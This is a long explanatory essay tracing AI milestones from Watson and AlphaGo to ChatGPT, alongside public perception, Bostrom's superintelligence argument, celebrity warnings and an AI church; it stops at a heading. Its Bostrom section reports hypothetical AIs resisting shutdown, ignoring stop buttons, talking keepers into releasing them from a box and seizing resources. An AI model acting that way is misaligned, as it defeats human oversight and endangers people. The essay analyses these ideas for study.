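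Watson took about four years of work, most of which viewers never saw. The win led many people to expect too much. IBM promoted Watson as an assistant for doctors, but medical questions are less likely than quiz questions to have one short, correct answer. The medical products disappointed, and in 2022 IBM sold most of that business. Hofstadter was unwilling to call either Deep Blue or Watson intelligent, as the blog Chance and Necessity (2014) notes.

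### AlphaGo

Go, Saffo's suggestion, took another twenty years. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with 35 in chess. Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search twelve moves deep would have to examine about 2 × 250⁶ positions. This would have taken Deep Blue six weeks, compared with half a minute for the same depth in chess. Programmers had also failed to find a list of features that scored a Go position reliably.

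DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owned, built AlphaGo. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain how two neural networks, many-layered descendants of Rosenblatt's perceptron, made the search for a move manageable. The policy network suggests which moves are worth considering, so the program can ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves available each turn. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program doesn't have to search to the end of the game.

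The team first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it could predict an expert's move 57% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44%. A copy of this network then played against versions of itself, and training adjusted its connections to favour moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. The team then trained the value network on another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, because when they had used many positions from the same games, the network had memorised the results instead of learning to judge the board.

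During a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation chose the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the policy network gave the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. If two moves have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and their averages stay equal, the search tries the first move first. After four tries, that move's bonus has fallen from 0.4 to 0.08 (setting the constant to 1), so the search tries the second, whose bonus is still 0.1. When a simulation reached a new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. After the simulations, AlphaGo played the move the search had tried most often.

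In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, and Silver and colleagues write that people had thought this was "at least a decade away".

In Go, unlike chess, the sudden jump in program strength was partly real. The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the best existing programs. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of more than 1,000 points, or about twenty years of progress at 50 points a year. The number is rough, since the opponents varied in strength and a second defeat would have cut the lead by over 100 points. AlphaGo also had precursors. Other researchers had already trained networks to predict expert moves, and one of these networks could beat a good program in about a tenth of their games. Still, the people who expected to wait ten years were extrapolating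 from methods that AlphaGo replaced, whereas those who dismissed the 1996 chess result had misread a steady trend.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in history, in Seoul. Lee had predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone so far from the edge of the board that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. DeepMind later said the program had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo could still choose such a move under the formula. A low *P* gives a move very little bonus, but if the few simulations that try it go well, its high *Q* makes the search return to it repeatedly.

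Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move of his own. The Chinese professional Gu Li called it the "hand of God", a phrase used this time to praise a human.

### Korea, China and a god of Go

The Korean Go association gave AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest professional rank. Within days of the match, the South Korean government announced about a trillion won (some $860 million) for AI research over five years. The government had already planned some of this spending, but officials presented it as a response to the shock of the match.

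In May 2017 an improved AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) describes apocalyptic predictions on social media and heavy pressure from the Chinese and international press. Sixth Tone (2017) found that most internet users supported Ke and called him a hero whatever the result. The authorities prevented live broadcasts in China. Two months later the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Writers often say that AlphaGo prompted the plan. The timing suggests that the 2016 match may have influenced it, but the Wuzhen match probably came too late, since a national strategy takes longer than two months to write.

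Ke had said in 2016 that he would not lose to AlphaGo. The following winter, the new version played 60 fast games online against leading professionals and won them all. Ke, who was among those beaten, concluded that people had explored very little of the depth of Go, according to 361points' *Thoughts on AlphaGo*. In Wuzhen he lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, though AlphaGo played to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin. Afterwards, KQED reports, he said that AlphaGo had been "quite humanlike" the year before but had become "like a god of Go". He lost the other two games.

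Go players talked about a god of Go, an imaginary perfect player, long before there were computers. Professionals used to debate how many extra stones they would need to beat him. Ke borrowed one divine attribute, near-perfect knowledge, and applied it only to the board. He was also describing how quickly AlphaGo had improved, from human to godlike in a year. Some coverage turned his comparison into a title. Fortune (2017) reported that he called AlphaGo "the God of Go", and Silicon Republic reported that he called it the new "Go god". Another professional, Stephanie Yin, more modestly called AlphaGo "a teacher for all of us", according to the American Go Association's *Ke Jie* (2017).

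DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the match. In December 2017 it announced AlphaZero, which started with the rules and random moves and learned only by playing itself, without any human games. AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, using the same method. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished version won 28 games and drew the rest.

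AlphaZero's four hours of training made headlines, but that figure understates the computation involved, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating practice games at the time. Its score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, or two years' progress at 50 points a year. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, which puts the lead closer to 50 points. These results were an ordinary improvement in chess strength. The more important advance was that one method could learn three games, provided each had exact rules and a clear result.

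Lee Sedol retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

### Thirty years of the New York Times

It is hard to tell whether the famous matches changed how people talked about AI. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) studied every New York Times article from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than three million articles. They found about 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph and rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked particular hopes and fears, such as better healthcare or losing control of AI.

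The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, with the AI winter, and reached its lowest point in 1995. The Deep Blue match affected the vocabulary of the coverage, since "chess" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI in the late 1990s. But the share didn't begin to rise steeply until late 2009, twelve years after the match. This was before Watson's victory and long before AlphaGo's. Fast and Horvitz are unsure of the cause, but they mention the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers that Horvitz had organised at Asilomar in California.

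Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds became more numerous after 2009. The workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic, so small changes in the balance mean little. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites other work that also did not find mainly negative news coverage of AI. Of the specific hopes and fears, the complaint that AI was advancing too slowly is the closest to perceived progress. It peaked in 1988 and then declined. It rose a little in the last few years, but many of the later articles discussed earlier disappointments.

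Fear of losing control of AI also grew. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned it was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. This is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a paragraph counted as a mention if a single worker marked it as one. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs had been selected wrongly. They found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper.

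Neither source represents the whole public. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. For readers of the Times, though, fear of losing control was becoming more common before AlphaGo played Lee. The articles from these years included warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, which followed Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence.

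## 2014 to 2017: the argument for superintelligence reaches the public

The argument behind the warnings from Musk and Hawking was almost fifty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

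Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage usually leave out two things. The first is the rest of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The second is the opening claim of his paper, that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. Good had used some of the earliest electronic computers to break German codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, and he was writing during the Cold War, so he had some reason to hope that a machine would rescue people again. He later changed his mind, and in biographical notes for an award in 1998 he wrote that "survival" should probably be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

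Good was an atheist, but he ended his paper's abstract with a religious joke, that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". A deus ex machina was a god whom Greek dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to rescue a hopeless plot, and in Genesis God makes man in his own image. Good was therefore casting the machine as a divine saviour. He repeated the line in 1998 next to his prediction of extinction, where it reads more like a warning about human flaws.

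Good's argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would stay large. If each generation designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, the machines after fifty generations are about 117 times as intelligent as the first. If the gain halves each time instead, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed Good's reasoning in detail and made explicit the missing premise that greater intelligence must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

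### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) expanded Good's page of reasoning into a book. He began with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a strong helper, before any of them has worked out how to tame an owl. He thought superintelligence somewhat likely to arrive within the century, but didn't claim that a breakthrough was near. He reported surveys of experts on the timing and warned that many of his points were "probably wrong". He also avoided the word "singularity" because it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura".

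One of the three possible forms of superintelligence Bostrom described is a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of thinking in a working day. Distance would be a serious obstacle at that speed, because sending a signal around the world at the speed of light would feel as long to such a mind as a jet flight feels to a person. A team of these minds might therefore have to share a building.

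A collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects. Bostrom's example is a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's rank, that planet would have 700,000 such geniuses alive at once. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, exceeding people by at least as much as people exceed chimpanzees or dolphins. Bostrom thought this was probably the most capable form, because some problems may not break into parts that lesser minds can solve separately. He also thought any of the three forms could eventually build the other two.

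He distinguished intelligence from other virtues, such as wisdom. A huge, well-coordinated organisation that could invent almost anything would count as superintelligent, but it might still be unwise enough to neglect some basic danger and destroy itself.

Bostrom's names for three ways of using a superintelligence sound more religious than his definitions. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues broad aims without waiting for orders. In the ancient world an oracle passed on the answers of a god, and "sovereign" is a traditional title for God.

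These systems differ less in power than their names suggest. Someone could ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions to do whatever a genie would have done, or even for a genie's source code. They differ mainly in the safety measures available. An oracle's makers can keep it in a "box", with no robot arms or internet connection, though it might still talk its keepers into letting it out. A genie could have a stop button, but it would ignore the button if carrying out the command had become its final goal. A sovereign's makers could not box it, but they could design it to favour no one, whereas an oracle or a genie would give enormous power to whoever controlled it.

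### The Riemann hypothesis and the solar system

Bostrom's best-known examples of disaster start from harmless requests. In one, an AI has the final goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. More computing power would improve its chances, so it converts the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion" because the damage comes from what the AI builds to reach its goal. Marvin Minsky had suggested a similar example earlier, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook.

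The AI in the example has no malice or wish to rule, and the example depends on two of his more general claims. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine clever enough to prove the hypothesis need not care about people. He also argues that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to acquire resources and protect itself, since it cannot finish its proof if someone switches it off.

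Bostrom argues that telling the AI to stop once it has finished would not solve the problem. He gives the example of an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so if it has no other goal, it would use any amount of matter and energy to reduce even a one-in-a-billion chance of error. The mathematical AI would keep checking its finished proof for ever for the same reason. Letting the AI accept any plan with a 95% chance of success would not be enough either, because the first such plan it finds might be the one that uses the whole solar system.

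Bostrom doesn't claim the problem is insoluble. An AI with a built-in penalty for large side effects, for instance, might behave differently. The example also assumes that the AI has become too powerful for anyone to stop, which depends partly on how quickly it improves.

### How fast could a machine improve itself?

*Superintelligence 6*, notes for an online reading group on the book, gives Bostrom's three speeds for the transition from human level to superintelligence: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). Bostrom compared these with six twentieth-century races for technologies such as the atomic bomb and the satellite, in which the runner-up finished between one month and five years behind. A transition lasting days would almost certainly be over before a rival's began, and the winner might then dominate the world. A transition lasting decades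 would probably produce several competing systems. The image of one supreme machine, like the single God of monotheism, therefore fits a fast transition much better than a slow one.

Bostrom expressed the speed of the climb as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power (*O*) is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by skill. Recalcitrance (*R*) is the difficulty of making further gains. Intelligence (*I*) grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. At first people supply most of the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, each gain in intelligence also increases the effort available for the next gain.

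The simplest model of this later stage makes optimisation power proportional to intelligence. The table below compares three assumptions about difficulty. In each, intelligence starts at 1 and initially rises at 1 unit a year.

| Difficulty of further gains | Rate of improvement | Intelligence after *t* years | After 1 year | After 10 years | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | *I* | e^*t* | 2.7 | 22,026 | 7 years |
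| Proportional to *I* | 1 | 1 + *t* | 2.0 | 11 | 999 years |
| Proportional to *I*² | 1/*I* | √(1 + 2*t*) | 1.7 | 4.6 | 500,000 years |

If difficulty is constant, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so its intelligence (*I*) grows exponentially. If difficulty is proportional to intelligence, the extra effort and difficulty cancel out, and the system gains the same amount every year. If difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, each gain slows the next. The square of *I* then grows by 2 units a year, so *I* grows like the square root of time.

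All three systems improve themselves forever, with each version smarter than the last, as Good described. Only the system with constant difficulty has an intelligence explosion. Early measurements would hardly distinguish them, since after one month they would be at 1.09, 1.08 and 1.08.

Bostrom worked through two cases, one in which the difficulty of improving an AI system stays constant and a more dramatic one in which it falls as the system's intelligence rises. In an example of the second case, outside effort alone has been doubling the system's ability every 18 months, and the system has just become able to contribute as much as all the people working on it. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months. Ability passes a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and at 18 months the formula gives an infinite value. Bostrom added that physical limits would slow the growth before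 then.

He gave two reasons why that difficulty might fall. By the time someone wrote software with human-level intelligence, there might already be enough computers to run huge numbers of copies of it, and the software could quickly absorb everything on the internet. He thought a slow climb was possible, but a fast or moderate one was more likely.

A critical comment in *Superintelligence 6* calls this case weak, because such gains come only once and developers had probably used them up already. The criticism now seems right, at least about the internet, because language models learn from a large part of it during training and so cannot get a sudden boost from reading it later.

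### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". Harris, in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, explains the usual argument that each round of self-improvement leaves a system better equipped for the next. But the next round may also be harder, and the argument crucially assumes that the difficulty does not grow as fast as the system's ability. If it did, there would be no acceleration.

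Thorstad expects this partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Computer chips are a well-known example. For decades the industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that each doubling had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Whether the chip figures show recalcitrance rising or falling also depends on the unit of measurement. If progress is measured in doublings, recalcitrance rose 18-fold, because the industry needed 18 times the effort to keep the same pace. If progress is measured in transistors, the effort needed for each one fell by a factor of more than 50,000, because the number gained per year rose about a millionfold over twenty doublings. Bostrom gives no unit for intelligence, so his equation cannot determine which result is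 correct.

No published reply to Thorstad seems to exist, but Bostrom's book suggests one. Bostrom had already argued that intelligence could climb fast even if difficulty rose moderately, as long as optimisation power grew quickly enough to outweigh it. If a more intelligent system can also obtain proportionally more computers, the effort grows with the square of its intelligence, *I*. Difficulty proportional to *I* then gives exponential growth instead of linear growth, and difficulty proportional to *I*² gives linear growth instead of square-root growth.

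This reply shows that an intelligence explosion could happen even if ideas get harder to find. It doesn't show that one is likely, because it assumes growth in effort, which needs its own evidence. Thorstad is right that the people predicting an explosion should supply that evidence. The disagreement is about how quickly effort grows compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find, so it has little to do with whether superintelligence resembles a god.

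### Musk's demon and Hawking's warning

*Superintelligence* became a New York Times best-seller, which was surprising for a book that The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* called a "dense meditation". Far more people must have heard the argument from celebrities than from Bostrom. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* quotes two of Musk's tweets from August 2014. In one, he recommended the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other, he said he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

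On 24 October 2014, Musk took a question about AI from the audience at an aerospace conference at MIT. He guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He then said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* reports his remark that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. Musk also called for government regulation, but the headlines were about the demon, as in Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

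Musk's comparison of AI to a demon captures part of Bostrom's argument. A magician's demon is much like Bostrom's genie, a powerful servant that obeys only while the precautions hold. Like Bostrom, Musk borrowed supernatural power from religion and left out goodness. But he added malice, which Bostrom's argument doesn't need. The AI in the Riemann example is dangerous even though its only goal is to find an answer. People who think the danger comes from malice may stop worrying when a machine is polite, or when they hear that machines have no feelings. Musk's wording also made the threat sound immediate, whereas Bostrom had been unsure whether superintelligence would arrive this century.

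Hawking's best-known warning came on 2 December 2014, when the BBC asked him about the new version of the system he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), a report from the news agency AFP, includes his reasoning. He said that, once developed, such an AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate", and that people would be unable to compete because biological evolution is slow.

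Hawking's two sentences summarize Good's intelligence explosion but leave out how difficult each further improvement would be. Intelligence improves at an "ever increasing rate" if that difficulty is constant or falling. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate stays the same, and if it rises faster, the rate declines. Hawking, a physicist, could easily have followed the mathematics, but a short answer in a television interview left no room for it.

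Hawking used no religious language in the BBC interview. The AI he described has overwhelming power but no interest in judging or saving anyone, and the comparison with the *Terminator* films came from AFP. Most people remember that interview, but he had been more balanced in May 2014, when he and three other scientists wrote in the Independent that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and that its creation might also be the last great event in human history. Their article described many of the benefits a saviour might bring, but as things that people might achieve with AI's help.

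### Way of the Future

The engineer Anthony Levandowski, who helped develop self-driving cars at Google and later worked for Uber, went much further than Musk or Hawking. In 2015 he quietly registered a non-profit religious corporation called Way of the Future. Its stated aim, as quoted by the University of Chicago Divinity School, was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society through understanding and worshipping that Godhead.

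Hardly anyone noticed the filing until Wired found it in September 2017. Solon (2017) then reported it in the Guardian. Levandowski was already in the news because Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, was suing Uber and accused him of taking its trade secrets there. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* describes bylaws, drafted during the case, that kept him as leader of the church until he resigned or died. In papers for the American tax authorities, the church gave its purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship" of an AI Godhead, according to Epstein's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Gizmodo Australia adds that the papers listed Levandowski as the church's "Dean".

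Levandowski explained the idea to Wired in November 2017. He said the coming machine would "effectively be a god", though not one that "makes lightning or causes hurricanes". He called it a god only because of its intelligence, and asked what else people would call something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human". Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* reported that he expected to have a gospel called "The Manual", public ceremonies and probably a place of worship. He did not expect the god to arrive "next week or next year".

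The phrase "a billion times smarter" has no clear meaning without a unit of intelligence, and even with one, readers couldn't tell from it when such a machine might exist. A billionfold gain takes about 21 years, a billion years or 500 quadrillion years, depending on which assumption in the table is used.

Levandowski's machine god wouldn't control the weather, but he gave it other attributes that Bostrom's argument doesn't support. Something has to be more than clever to deserve worship. The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously* reports that he also hoped the machine would see people as "beloved elders" and take care of them. He hoped it would let them keep some rights while it was in charge, which would make it a kind ruler and protector. But he only hoped for this kindness, and the theory of an intelligence explosion gives no reason to expect a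 machine to be grateful to its makers.

The coverage is good evidence that editors found an AI church interesting, but most of it concerned one man's paperwork and plans, so it shows little about how many people shared the belief.

Levandowski had closed the church by early 2021 and given its funds to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. He relaunched it in November 2023, after chatbots had made AI widely familiar. He told Bloomberg that he used the word "church" because he believed AI would fulfil many of the expectations people have of religion, according to DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church* (2023). In remarks relayed by Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*, he also asked what AI would mean for the jobs of people in rural America, and presented the church as a way for them to "participate and shape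 the public discourse" about how companies build AI.

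## 2019 to 2023: systems that converse, and the rise in public attention

By the time Levandowski relaunched his church in November 2023, tens of millions of people had talked with an AI system. Previously, most people had learned about AI progress second-hand. Few people watching AlphaGo could judge its moves, and even professional commentators thought move 37 was a mistake. By contrast, anyone who can read can judge a reply in their own language and test the system with a question they already know the answer to.

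People also react socially to conversation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) cites research from the 1990s showing that people apply etiquette and stereotypes to computers without consciously believing the machines are human-like. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had seen signs of this much earlier with ELIZA, a program he described in 1966 that imitated a therapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

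### From predicting text to following instructions

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers split a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For the text "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty is 3.9 if the network gives "Paris" a probability of 2%, and 0.1 if it gives 90%. Over a vast number of adjustments, the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help with prediction. To write, it chooses a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

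A model at this stage only continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might add "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the internet. OpenAI (2022) described how it turned such a model into a chatbot. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to score replies. In the usual version of this method, if one reply scores *d* points more than another, the probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). The Elo formula in chess uses the same curve, and a 2-point lead here means an 88% chance of being preferred. OpenAI then adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

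This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of, which may be wrong. OpenAI admitted that the final stage of training had "no source of truth" to check replies against. It also said that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

Tuning can change people's opinion of a model more than a large increase in size does. In tests that OpenAI reported in early 2022, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the untuned GPT-3, although InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The tuned models also made up facts less often, so the raters weren't responding only to a more pleasant manner.

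### GPT-2 and GPT-3

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about eight million web pages. In OpenAI's best-known example, a person wrote two sentences about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a fluent news story. OpenAI needed ten tries to get that story, and it still contained the error of giving the unicorns four horns.

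OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It first published a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. Meanwhile, newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In August two young computer scientists built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

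GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training. When OpenAI asked people whether a person or GPT-3 had written a short news article, they were right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But access was limited, because OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers connect their own software to a model, and kept a waiting list until November 2021.

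Most people knew GPT-3 only from samples that someone had selected. In September 2020 the Guardian published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?", which its editors had assembled from eight attempts by GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained in July that the "hype is way too much".

### Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have good and bad experiences. Lemoine's job was to test whether LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. He published conversations with it that included a reply about a deep fear of being turned off. Google said it had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence against it, and fired Lemoine in July.

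Lemoine's questions had invited these replies. He told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A system that predicts plausible text tends to answer yes to a question like that. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that it had told her what she wanted to hear, but the same objection applies equally to his own evidence.

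Lemoine, who described himself as a priest, said he viewed LaMDA as a person because of his religious beliefs. In religious terms, he treated it as a creature with a soul rather than as a god. He compared it to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics, and he wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it.

In February 2022 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". Anthis and colleagues surveyed American adults at the end of 2021 and again in spring 2023, and found that people had become more willing to attribute minds to AI. In 2023 one in five believed that some AI system was already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. The LaMDA story and the launch of ChatGPT both fell between the two surveys, so the results can't show how much each contributed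 to the change.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* suggests that OpenAI may have learned from Lemoine's case. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to make clear that it was an AI system. Its stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged in training, rather than being written into the software, because human raters ranked such replies highly.

### Why ChatGPT and not its predecessors?

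OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and it had a million users within five days. Willison (2023) quotes an account that some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT, a member of the GPT-3.5 series, in early 2022. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who worked on the chatbot. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told him that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not "differ substantially" on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. He also admitted that the team didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread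 so fast.

These people knew the models well, but they also had a reason to play down ChatGPT's novelty. OpenAI had prepared for the release much as it had for earlier ones, reasoning that the model posed no completely new risk, and that decision would look careless if ChatGPT had been a great leap. Even so, the dates support their account.

A chat window was not enough by itself to attract the public, however. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot months before ChatGPT, and that it flopped. BlenderBot used a weaker model than ChatGPT did, while GPT-3.5 was strong but used mainly by developers. ChatGPT put a strong model behind a chat window, and it was free with no waiting list.

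OpenAI had also improved the model's behaviour in conversation. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said that adding conversational data had "a big positive impact", and Schulman said ChatGPT was better at inferring what a user wanted. The case for the interface is strong in terms of raw ability, but it leaves out a gain in usefulness that barely showed up on standard benchmarks.

### The technical step and the reaction

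The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users by the end of December 2022 and 100 million monthly users in January, as ITIF (2023) reports. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram two and a half years. The January figure, which became one of the most repeated facts about AI, is an estimate based on web traffic. UBS cited an average of about 13 million visitors a day, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Khaleej Times reported much lower figures from two people who knew the actual numbers. They put ChatGPT at more than 30 million users after two months and roughly 5 million visits a day.

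The famous figure could be about three times too high, though the two sources may have counted users differently. Even 30 million was extraordinary, given that Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million and OpenAI counted only tens of thousands of developers building on GPT-3 in 2021.

Press coverage grew more slowly than the number of users. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, which published an average of 132 articles a month about AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 842 in the six months after. The abstract gives this as a tenfold rise, but these figures show a little over sixfold. The true increase may be smaller still, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages.

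Benchmark scores had not risen at the same times as public attention. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, GPT-3.5 scored 70%, and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. The largest gain, 26 points, came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, before most people had tried either, and the public encountered it all at once in ChatGPT. Gradual progress looked sudden, as it had in chess, but this time because the public had lacked access.

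Coverage also became more alarmed. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to identify language about danger, and found that the share of articles containing it rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because many more articles were appearing, the number containing such language rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. Two people then read a sample of 400 sentences that the software had identified, half from before the launch and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's.

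*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead found a neutral to positive tone in 24,827 articles from 2018 to 2023. But more than 3,000 of these came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. Articles about regulation and security were neutral to negative. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that tweets about generative AI were also mostly positive. People who post about a new tool have often chosen to try it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what others think.

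### GPT-4 and the two letters

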